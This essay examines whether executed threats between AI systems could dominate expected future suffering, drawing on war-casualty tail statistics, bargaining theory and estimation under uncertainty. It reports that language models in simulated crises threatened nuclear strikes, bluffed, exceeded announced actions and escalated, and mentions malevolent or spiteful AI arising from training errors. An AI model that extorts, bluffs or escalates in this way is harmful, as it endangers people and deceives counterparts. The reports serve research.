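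In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset studied 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 from the Correlates of War database. He found that a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. He reports an exponent of 1.53, which describes how quickly the probability of each particular size falls as size increases. The tail index describes how quickly the chance of exceeding a size falls, and it is always lower by 1, so here it is 0.53.

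*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and fits the tail to the 331 that killed more than 25,000. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) compares several databases of conflicts with records of natural disasters. *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* gives an older estimate for wars.

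| Deaths in | Source | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 0.53 |
| Conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 |
| Wars, 1816–1980 | *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* | 0.80 |
| Conflicts, 1946–2008 | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.54 |
| Conflicts, 1989–2014 | the same | 0.64 |
| Earthquakes | the same | 0.51 |
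| Storms | the same | 0.65 |

All these values of the tail index are below 1, which means that outcomes ten times as large are less than ten times as rare. Each tenfold step in size therefore adds more to the average than the step before, and the average is infinite unless something limits the size of outcomes. Neither the share formula nor Baumann's formula for the Gini coefficient applies when the tail index is below 1.

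A war cannot kill more people than the world's population. If war deaths followed a simple power law with a tail index of 0.67, from 25,000 deaths up to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, the worst 1 percent of wars would account for about 86 percent of expected deaths. Extreme outcomes would clearly dominate by Baumann's test.

Researchers dispute much of this evidence. Clauset acknowledges that there have been few large wars to study. A lognormal distribution fits the same interstate wars about equally well, and curves that fit past wars similarly can give very different probabilities for wars larger than any in the record. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel also object to the database, Correlates of War. It leaves out early wars unless Britain or France recognized the states fighting them, so it lists no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between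 1816 and 1913. They prefer a newer database with 252 conventional wars, but it counts only deaths in battle. It therefore records about 100,000 deaths for the Taiping Rebellion in China, in which tens of millions of people are thought to have died.

The other dispute is about whether war has changed. Clauset finds that the relative peace since 1945 could easily be luck. If nothing has changed, there is a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. The recent pattern would have to last about another 100 years to show that something had changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, use a method that covers the whole range of war sizes and find that the distribution probably changed, most likely in 1950. Spagat and colleagues find that conventional wars have started much less often since then. They think the great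 powers learned from the Korean War to limit their conflicts. If so, rivals can learn to avoid some very destructive wars, as sceptics expect AI systems to do. But fewer wars would not necessarily mean a thinner tail, because the wars that still happened could vary in size as much as before.

### What carries over to threats

The record of wars gives some reason not to assume that all executed threats would be about equally severe. It gives much less reason to think that their severity has an unusually fat tail, because earthquakes and storms have tails about as fat as those of wars. Incidental suffering could have a fat tail too.

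The tail index itself probably doesn't carry over, because war deaths accumulate in a way that suffering from an executed threat might not. Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied how the number of deaths changes from year to year in wars since 1946. They found that some wars become so large because they escalate, while a long war can stay small. A conflict between the Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in four. The death toll in a civil war occasionally grows tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, about as often as it shrinks by the same factor, and a few such jumps in a row produce an enormous war. Without escalation, their model no longer produced wars as large as the real ones.

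A threatener, by contrast, chooses the severity of its threat in advance. The threat must be large enough to sway the target, but making it much larger might only take more resources and make it harder to believe. This could keep most threats within a fairly narrow range of severity. A fat tail could still appear if rivals kept answering threats with larger ones, or if some threateners controlled vastly more resources than others. Clauset and colleagues find that even human conflicts differ in how they escalate, as civil wars tend to die down once they become very large, whereas interstate wars can keep escalating.

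The result also depends on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports tail indices of about 1.5 for the separate attacks and battles within a war, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars. Counting each executed threat separately might likewise give a much thinner tail than adding up all the threats in a conflict. The relevant tail is that of executed threats. If threateners carried out larger threats less often, this tail would be thinner than the tail for all threats made.

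### Why the average is hard to estimate

Clauset uses height to show how strange averages become when a few extreme values affect them so much. If heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average as now (about 1.7 metres), some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see mostly tiny people, and would usually underestimate the average until they measured someone extremely tall.

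Small samples also tend to underestimate expected harm when much of it comes from rare disasters. Suppose that half of all expected harm comes from outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. A researcher with 100 observations has a 99 percent chance of seeing none of them, and would then probably estimate about half the true average harm.

Cirillo and Taleb tried to correct for this in their data on wars. They first scaled up each conflict's death toll in proportion to how much the world population has grown since. They then stretched the scale so that the limit of 7.2 billion deaths moved to infinity, fitted the tail there, and converted the result back. They call the resulting average the "shadow mean". For conflicts with at least 145,000 population-adjusted deaths, the recorded average was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean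 was between about 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

The correction depends on the limit. When Cirillo and Taleb raised it from 7.2 to 9 billion deaths, the shadow mean rose to 40.4 million. This change is small because people know roughly how many humans a war could kill, but they don't know how much suffering an AI system could create. With a tail index of two thirds, the average grows with the cube root of the limit. So if two researchers agreed about all ordinary threats but their estimates of the worst possible threat differed by a factor of a trillion, their averages would differ by a factor of 10,000.

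### When there is no finite average

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that an expected value can become infinite even when the underlying distribution has a thin tail. He called this result the dismal theorem. Suppose an economist is forecasting how much consumption will grow or shrink over the next two centuries. Growth follows a bell curve, but the economist has to estimate the curve's width from past data. Accounting for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into a distribution with fatter tails, in which the probability of a collapse falls only as a power of its size.

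An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the standard economic model that Weitzman uses, its value rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative. This rise eventually outpaces the power-law decline in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

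Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption. He ties it to the value society places on its own survival, based on what it would pay to reduce the risk of its destruction, much as economists value individual lives. In his example, the minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption if this value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. The answer grows without limit as the value does, so it depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

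Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone don't produce the result. The harm of a collapse must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and a firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity would prevent the infinity. His example is a rule about how far from a fault people may build. A planner considers rarer and rarer earthquakes and checks whether the safe distance changes. If it soon settles at 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes hardly matter. If it grows without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best rule.

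Nordhaus found no evidence that climate change is like this. He looked at falls in economic output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated a tail index of about 4 for disasters in general and a little over 2 for the very worst. These tails are much thinner than those of war deaths. He also pointed out that an infinite expected loss need not affect a decision. For instance, if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would not change which policy is best.

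Weitzman's infinity comes from how he values consumption, so it doesn't carry over directly to a formula that just adds up suffering. The expected suffering from a threat is infinite only if the tail index of its severity is 1 or less and severity has no upper limit. A civilization with finite resources could create only a finite amount of suffering, but we can be less sure that resources will always be finite.

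The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* (2022) that we can't rule out endless growth. He imagines humanity spread over many isolated clusters of planets. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding one is at least as likely as dying out. If the two are equally likely, the clusters' combined lifespan has a tail index of 0.5, about the same as deaths in interstate wars. An average year in a cluster might be good or bad, so the expected good and the expected bad are both infinite, and their sum is undefined.

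If this model has any probability above zero of being right, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. We could then never use ordinary expected value theory to rank one option above another, or even to judge two identical options equally good. Wilkinson considers this absurd. He discusses decision rules that treat risk differently, and proposes an extended version of expected value theory that can compare options with undefined expected values.

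Someone who counts only suffering would have no infinite good to set against the infinite bad, so expected suffering in Wilkinson's model would simply be infinite, whether or not anyone made threats. It can still make sense to ask whether threats are the largest source. The infinity comes from the number of clusters and how long they last, and this scale can cancel when suffering from threats and suffering from other causes both depend on it. People could then compare how much suffering each would produce in an average cluster per year, provided that larger futures aren't more prone to one than to the other.

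### Whether threats make up the tail

Even if a few terrible futures contain most of the expected suffering, that suffering may have causes other than executed threats. Suppose that the worst 1 percent of futures hold 80 percent of all expected suffering, and that executed threats cause the suffering in one of every 20 of these futures. If all causes are equally severe, threats account for 5 percent of the suffering in these futures and 4 percent of the total. If threats are 20 times as severe as the other causes, they account for about 41 percent of the total. For threats in these futures to account for more than half of all expected suffering, they would have to cause more than 62.5 percent of the suffering in these futures.

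Sadistic dictators or malevolent AI could instead cause the extreme suffering in the tail. DiGiovanni also includes rulers who inflict extreme punishments on people who break their rules, and describes how malevolent AI could arise by accident. Training might happen to favor a wish to harm others, or a slight error in making an AI care about suffering might lead it to try to create suffering instead of preventing it. Something similar happened on a small scale when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as many of them as it could.

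Some of these alternatives could be worse than an executed threat. A threatener needs only enough suffering to influence its target, whereas an AI that wanted suffering for its own sake might use everything it controlled to create more. So a high physical limit on suffering is not by itself a reason to worry more about threats than about the alternatives.

The case for threats is stronger if they are much more likely than the other deliberate causes. They might be, since a threatener doesn't have to want anyone to suffer, while a sadistic dictator or a malevolent AI must have unusual goals. But the number of futures with executed threats also depends on how often threateners carry out their threats, which we can't infer from the shape of the tail.

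The most extreme outcomes may also include s-risks that no one has identified yet. Baumann therefore thinks someone could accept that extreme outcomes dominate expected suffering and still prefer measures that would help in many different futures over measures aimed at one scenario, such as threats.

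## How often threats are carried out, and whether larger ones are carried out less

The causes that can lead rational countries to war can also lead a rational threatener to carry out a threat. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how such wars can happen even though war destroys things both sides want. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AI, and Clifton builds on it to explain conflict between AI systems.

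### Why rational parties carry out threats

Suppose two countries both want a territory worth $100 million. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. The winner would get $80 million, so war is worth $40 million to each country on average. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $40 million.

Hidden information can rule out such a split. If each country believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects $56 million from war. Satisfying both would take $112 million, but they have only $100 million to share. They could settle if each put its chances at 60 percent, since each would then expect only $48 million from war. Comparing evidence might correct their beliefs, but each country gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can trust what the other says.

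*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models threats like Alice's as a game with hidden information. If Bob knew that pressing the button would leave Alice worse off, he would refuse and she would back down. But some threateners might benefit from carrying out the threat, and the target may not know whether it faces one of them.

Bob pays only if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that Alice is serious. If 5 percent of threateners like her are serious, every target in Bob's position refuses, and 5 percent of the threats are carried out. If 15 percent are serious, every target pays, and no threats are carried out.

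Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose one of the two countries is growing stronger and will have an 80 percent chance of winning next year. It could then expect $64 million from war, so its rival could hope for at most $36 million in a settlement. The rival might prefer to fight now, which would give it $40 million on average. The growing country would be willing to promise to ask for less next year, but it would then have a strong incentive to break the promise. Goldstein thinks this problem would be severe with AI, whose capabilities can improve suddenly. Similarly, a target of extortion, Bob, may refuse to pay because Alice can't credibly promise not to repeat the threat tomorrow.

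Threats can also lead to disaster when both sides make promises they can't break. Alice might commit to pressing the button unless Bob pays, while Bob, who hasn't heard about this yet, commits to never paying. Each may have had good reason to expect the other to give way. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

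### What greater capability would change

More capable AI systems might be much better at sharing information. If every system could prove how strong it was, the strongest would do so, and rivals would then assume that any silent system was weaker. The next strongest would then reveal its strength too, and so on. Inspecting copies could work even for a system that feared exposing a weakness, if the inspectors reported only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. Clifton cites a result that systems always have an equilibrium without wasteful conflict if they can share information under agreed conditions and bind themselves to agreements.

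He gives several reasons why they might not reach it. Early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Building a more transparent successor might take so long that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Some limits may also be permanent. For example, running simulations that use a lot of resources might be the only way to learn how willing a vast civilization is to fight.

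Partial progress could make matters worse, because systems that can commit more credibly may commit to more threats. In Baumann's game, for example, if the share of serious threateners rose from 1 to 9 percent, Bob would still refuse, and the execution rate would rise equally. The rate would fall to zero only once the share passed 10 percent and Bob started paying.

Incompatible commitments are harder to prevent. The ability to make binding commitments helps cause them, and a more capable system may still not learn in time what its rival has committed to. Clifton suggests that systems could add a backup procedure to their commitments for settling clashes, and a further procedure in case the backups clash too. Surrogate goals could also make a clash less harmful, but both remedies have to be in place beforehand.

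### Attitudes to risk, and spite

An AI system's attitude to risk could make it more or less likely to fight. In the example of the territory, war offers each country a 50 percent chance of $80 million. A country that dislikes risk might value this gamble the same as a certain $20 million, and two such countries could agree on any split that gave each at least that much. A country that likes risk might value the gamble the same as a certain $57 million, and two such countries could not agree on any split. Both would rather toss a coin for the undamaged territory than fight over it, but that would work only if the loser honoured the result.

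Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to dislike risk, so that they would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100. An AI with the wrong goals might then accept a modest payment rather than attempt a rebellion that would probably fail. Developers would have to train on small gambles to keep the cost down, but the danger comes from enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* uses the language model Qwen3-8B to test whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to astronomically high ones.

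Risk aversion could also make a system easier to extort. Suppose Bob has $10,000 and his utility is the square root of his wealth, so each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before. He would then pay the $1,000 Alice demands if he thought the chance of her pressing the button was above about 5 percent, instead of 10 percent. If most targets were like him, there might be fewer executed threats but more threats overall. An AI that is cautious about resources might also not be cautious about suffering.

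Some systems might be spiteful, meaning that they want to harm their rivals. A spiteful system loses less by carrying out a threat, because the harm to its target partly makes up for its own losses. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be so spiteful that it loses nothing overall from conflict, but he describes how training could produce milder spite. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system can do well by lowering its opponents' scores, even if this also lowers its own somewhat.

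### What the human record shows

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) introduced a dataset of more than 200 military threats meant to make another state do something, rather than to deter it from acting. In this dataset, threats from states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. One explanation is that a nuclear attack would be so damaging to the attacker that targets don't believe the threat.

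Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded 30 percent of the time. They expect success to be more likely when the threatener could do much more nuclear damage than its opponent. If 30 percent of targets gave in, threateners carried out at most 70 percent of their threats and may have carried out none. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no threat of nuclear attack made since then has been carried out, although some failed threats may have led to conventional fighting.

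This is some evidence that states carry out their most destructive threats less often. But the nuclear age has been short, and nobody could have studied the record if a crisis had ended in all-out nuclear war.

Governments carry out threats of economic sanctions much more often. The New York Times (2022) reported an estimate that governments fully achieved 35 percent of their objectives when they imposed sanctions. Sanctions look more successful when researchers also count cases in which a government only threatened them (Morgan, 2025, *Sanction threats*). A target that expects sanctions to hurt may give in to the threat, so governments end up imposing sanctions on the more stubborn targets.

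This kind of selection makes execution rates easy to misread. Imagine that 100 kidnappers each demand a ransom. Eighty families believe the kidnapper and pay, and the hostages come home. Twenty refuse, and four of those kidnappers kill their hostages. The execution rate is 4 percent of all threats, but someone who looked only at the refusals would find 20 percent. Someone who had only the police files on the four murders couldn't calculate a rate.

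These figures don't show what the other 80 kidnappers would have done if the families had refused to pay. They may have been more dangerous than the rest, which would explain why the families believed them. If 60 of the 80 were serious and every family refused, the execution rate would rise from 4 to 64 percent. Fewer people might then take up kidnapping, but those who still did would kill more often. Similarly, if AI systems adopted a policy of never giving in, threateners might carry out many threats of a kind that human targets would have given in to.

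### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by simulating conflicts between language models and recording every move. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

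The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents became less aggressive on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats but consistently failed to back them up with comparable action. Payne doesn't count how many refused threats the models carried out, so the experiment gives no execution rate.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and models threatened large-scale nuclear strikes in 76 percent. But they reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents built into the simulation, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one.

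In one of those cases, Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, and an accident turned it into all-out war. For much of the game, GPT-5.2 had announced stronger actions than it took, so Gemini had some reason to doubt it. But the game was about to end with GPT-5.2 losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of games without one.

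Of Claude's highly aggressive actions, 60 percent were more severe than it had announced and none were less severe. This may not contradict the idea that larger threats are more often empty, because the figures group Claude's moves by what it did, not by what it threatened. If Claude announced a massive attack and then did almost nothing, the bluff would count among its low-level actions.

Payne also found that no model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the options were concessions. A threatener has more occasions to carry out its threats when its opponents never concede. When two copies of Claude played each other, they reached nuclear use by turn 4, even though each rated the other highly credible.

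Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in a range of nuclear scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. GLM recommended a nuclear threat in 22 percent of its answers. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

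The models chose between threatening and attacking, but never had to decide what to do after a target refused, so dividing one figure by the other would not give an execution rate. Their answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, reordering the options, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the questions.

An experiment by Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, comes closer to testing why conflicts happen. In each period, two models chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. Mutual peace was better for both than mutual attack, but each did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful while its opponent attacked. Neither could bind itself to peace. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

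| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of periods | 65 percent |
| Three players | 81.3 percent |
| Players know there are exactly ten periods | 100 percent |
| Players can send each other messages | 42.5 percent |

The known ending creates a commitment problem because nobody can punish an attack in the last period. Each side therefore expects the other to attack then, which removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. Messages helped even though they were not binding. This gives some support to the sceptics, who expect advanced systems to communicate far better.

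The wording of the prompt also affects how much models escalate. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented coercion as a real possibility. In English, prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level.

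These experiments are weak evidence about far more capable systems. The models were playing roles, and some of the instructions pushed them towards violence. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever failed to strike first faced certain destruction. The models also couldn't inspect each other's code or sign binding treaties, which are the abilities that make sceptics optimistic. But the experiments count against the idea that skill at strategic reasoning is enough to keep the peace, because Payne's models reasoned in detail about credibility and their opponents' beliefs and still escalated.

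### Why the size of a threat matters

None of this evidence gives an execution rate that applies to every threat. The rate could depend on severity, and even a weak dependence would greatly change how much the largest threats contribute to expected suffering.

Suppose the severity of AI systems' threats follows a power law with a tail index of 0.8, the older estimate for deaths in wars. Threats ten times as severe are then about 6.3 times as rare. If the execution rate is the same for all threats, each tenfold step in severity contributes 10 ÷ 6.3, or about 1.6, times as much expected suffering as the step before. If the rate is instead inversely proportional to the square root of severity, it falls by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, so each step contributes about half as much expected suffering as the one before.

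In general, if the tail index is a and the execution rate falls as severity to the power b, then

contribution of each tenfold step ÷ contribution of the step before = 10^(1 − a − b)

The table shows the result for a tail index of 0.8.

| Execution rate when severity rises tenfold | Each step compared with the one before | Sixth step, if the first contributes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (b = 0) | 1.6 times | 10 |
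| Falls to about a third (b = 0.5) | 0.5 times | 0.03 |
| Falls to a tenth (b = 1) | 0.16 times | 0.0001 |

The contributions stop growing if the execution rate falls by just 37 percent with each tenfold increase in severity. In the last row, the rate falls by 90 percent with each such increase. This makes the product r × S the same for every threat, so proponents could no longer argue that extreme severity makes up for a low execution rate.

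### The least probability that still works

A rational threatener might behave much as in the last row. Imagine that Alice can bind herself to a lottery. If Bob refuses, a computer will press the button with a fixed probability that he can check in advance. Pressing it costs her money, so she wants the lowest probability that would still persuade him to pay. This is

minimum probability = demand ÷ severity

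where both amounts reflect how much Bob cares about them. For a demand of $1,000 and a button that destroys $10,000, the minimum is 10 percent. If the button destroyed $1 million of Bob's property, 0.1 percent would be enough. Should Bob refuse anyway, his expected loss would be $1,000 in both cases.

Baumann's game implies a similar limit even without a lottery. Bob refuses only when the probability of execution multiplied by the harm is less than what he would lose by giving in. So if he judges the probability correctly, he never expects to lose more by refusing than by giving in, even when the threatened harm is a trillion times as large as the demand.

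The limit can be high if the demand is vast. A target that cared about happiness as well as suffering might accept a great deal of suffering rather than give up control of half a galaxy. The limit also applies separately to each refused threat, so a target that refused a thousand threats could face a thousand times the expected harm.

Another reason large threats are less likely to be carried out is that targets give in more readily when they have more to lose. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the opposite worry about surrogate goals, that a model might be less inclined to give in if it knew a threat could do its user no real harm.

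Even clashes between commitments can become rarer as they become more damaging. Suppose two systems each decide whether to commit to demanding $1,000 from the other. If only one commits, the other pays. If both commit, they clash and each loses $10,000. In one equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour, each commits 10 percent of the time and they clash 1 percent of the time. If a clash would instead cost each $1 million, each commits only 0.1 percent of the time, and the chance of a clash falls to one in a million. Each system's expected loss from clashes falls from $100 to $1.

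### When larger threats are no rarer

That result requires each system to judge the other's caution correctly. The worse a clash would be, the more reason each has to expect the other to hold back. If both become confident enough of this, both may commit, which would make a clash certain.

The lottery also requires a threatener that is able and willing to commit to a probability. Some may only be able to commit to carrying out a threat for certain or not at all, and others may think a lottery looks weak. Suppose a threat is a million times as severe as the demand, and the threatener will certainly carry it out if the target refuses. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the target has already committed to refusing, the expected harm is 1,000 times the demand.

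A spiteful threatener, which values the harm itself, may find more severe threats more attractive to carry out, so it could carry them out more often. It wouldn't look for the lowest probability of execution that still makes the threat work.

The calculation can also go wrong when the threat would harm someone other than the target. Suppose an AI system cares about the suffering of digital minds only a hundredth as much as it would on reflection. A threatener must then be 100 times as likely to carry out the threat to get the same response. The expected harm still looks no larger than the demand to the target, but it is 100 times as large as it looks by the standard the target would have accepted on reflection.

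Errors could matter most, because nothing guarantees that they become rarer in proportion to severity. Suppose threateners deliberately carry out refused threats with the minimum probability, and errors add one in a million to the execution rate at every severity. For threats a thousand times as severe as the demand, the deliberate rate is 1 in 1,000, so errors add little. For threats a billion times as severe, the deliberate rate is one in a billion, and errors cause a thousand times as many executions as deliberate choices. The expected harm is then about 1,000 times the demand, and each further tenfold step in severity again contributes about 1.6 times as much as the last. Governments guard nuclear weapons more carefully than rifles, and AI systems might likewise take more care with larger threats. That care would have to keep improving over many orders of magnitude to prevent the largest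 threats from dominating.

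## Whether such small probabilities can be estimated

There are no records of threats between powerful AI systems, so nobody can look up whether such systems would carry out one threat in 1,000 or one in a billion. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, executed threats contribute as much to expected suffering as incidental suffering does if the rate is one in 1,000, but only a millionth as much if it is one in a billion.

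Even a perfect record of a few hundred threats would be too small to distinguish between these rates. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of 200 threats, about the size of Sechser's dataset, would have an 82 percent chance of containing no executions. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would start to look doubtful only after about 3,000 threats without an execution, and a rate of one in a million only after about 3 million. Engineers can estimate rates this low because they have so many cases. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the rate of disasters such as building collapses at perhaps one per million structures per year, or lower. At one per million, a country with 10 million buildings would still have about ten collapses a year.

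*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on judging AI risks, answers a similar complaint by arguing that the difference between AI and other risks is one of degree. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the paper is about AI disasters in general, to which many experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Two reasonable people's estimates of the probability of an executed threat could differ by a factor of a million.

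### Pulling a rough estimate towards a prior

Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5 stars, since three good reviews could easily be a fluke. Holden Karnofsky uses this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argues that people should pull a rough estimate towards a prior, meaning what they would have expected before they saw the estimate. This adjustment, called shrinkage, should be larger when the estimate is rougher.

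If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves, then

adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

where s is the spread of the prior and e is the spread of the error. Suppose someone calculates that a dollar spent on preventing executed threats does 10 billion times as much good as a dollar spent on a typical project. That is ten orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Her prior is that the dollar would do no more good than usual, with a spread of one order of magnitude. The calculation multiplies many guesses together, so its error has a spread of five. The adjusted estimate is

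(0 ÷ 1 + 10 ÷ 25) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 25) = 0.38 orders of magnitude

which is a factor of about 2.4. Her median estimate has fallen from 10 billion times as much good to 2.4 times.

Expected value depends on the average, though, which is about 31 here because a few very high possibilities raise it. The average was already about 14 before she made the calculation, so the calculation only about doubled it.

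Some people try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99 percent chance that such a calculation is worthless. In this example, that discount would still leave a factor of a million. GiveWell considers such discounts far too small because they ignore how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. If the error grows in proportion to the size of the claim, larger claims can even count for less. Karnofsky thinks a stranger's threat to harm one person should carry more weight than the same stranger's threat to harm 100 people.

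Comparing many causes adds another bias. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. If ten sources of future suffering are equally large, and a researcher's estimate of each is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate will typically be about 30 times too high. If executed threats rank first in such a comparison, some of their lead is probably due to luck.

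### Priors with fat tails

The estimate shrinks so much in the example because the prior nearly rules it out. Steven Kaas makes this objection in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, paid him to write. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10²² times less likely than one at the centre.

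A slightly less confident prior gives a much higher expected value. Suppose our donor allows a 1 percent chance that the spread among projects is five orders of magnitude instead of one. The estimate of 10 billion fits the wider spread better, so the probability of that spread rises to 1.8 percent. If the wider spread is correct, her median estimate is that the dollar does 100,000 times as much good as usual. Even counted only at that median, this possibility adds 1,800 to the expected value, compared with about 31 from everything else. Her overall median rises only from 2.4 to 2.5.

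With a power-law prior, the result depends on the tail index. Kaas's example uses a tail index of 1.5 and measures projects by lives saved per million dollars. The chance that a project saves at least 1,000 lives is then 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. The larger effect is 100 times as valuable but 1,000 times less likely, so evidence favoring it by a factor of ten would make up the difference. With a tail index of 1, no such evidence would be needed.

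Karnofsky agrees that the key question is whether the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. He thinks any prior for which it doesn't will have strange and problematic implications. Kaas replies that a probability has to come from a model of the world, not from a preference for the decisions it leads to. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts shrinkage but denies that a bell curve or a lognormal distribution is the right prior for extreme cases.

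People may also mistakenly lower an estimate twice for the same reason. A researcher who sets the execution rate at 1 in 1,000 may have already lowered it from a higher figure because conflict is wasteful, and someone using that estimate may then lower it again on the same grounds.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) later explained that he didn't want people to adjust the probabilities themselves, up or down. He prefers to compare several ways of judging an action as a whole and to give the roughest ones the least weight. He objects to people who aren't confident enough to put a probability below one in a million, but then confidently conclude that donating to a charity saves 10⁴⁴ lives on average. But his own model uses medians, because extremely fat tails gave him unrealistically high averages, so it is a poor guide to expected suffering, which depends on the average.

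### Assigning a probability without evidence

Proponents might answer that they don't need to know the execution rate, as long as it isn't negligible. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) criticizes people who defend an implausible claim about the distant future by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1 percent, without offering substantial new evidence. He is discussing claims about extinction and the number of future people, but his objection also applies to claims about threats.

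One of Thorstad's reasons is that anyone can invent more claims with enormous stakes. He imagines a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. We could give Carol a nontrivial probability, then do the same for a benevolent ruler named Darryl, and keep adding such claims forever. Thorstad thinks the only way to avoid this is to argue about which claims are more plausible.

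He also points out that most detailed claims about the future must have very low probabilities. If a million possible futures exclude one another, their average probability can't be more than one in a million. A detailed claim therefore normally starts with a low probability, and it takes evidence to raise it.

An executed threat that causes astronomical suffering might require six things: rival AI systems of similar power, a target that cares about suffering, huge numbers of minds that can suffer, a threat, a refusal, and a threatener that follows through. If each has a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, the combined probability is one in a million. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is one in a trillion.

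The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticizes, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He argued that showing a claim is probably false doesn't remove it from the calculation, because even a 1 percent chance can matter more than everything else when the stakes are very high. Chappell also thinks reasonable people can start from different priors, and that neither side may insist its own are correct until proven wrong. He thinks refusing to give any number amounts to giving the possibility no weight.

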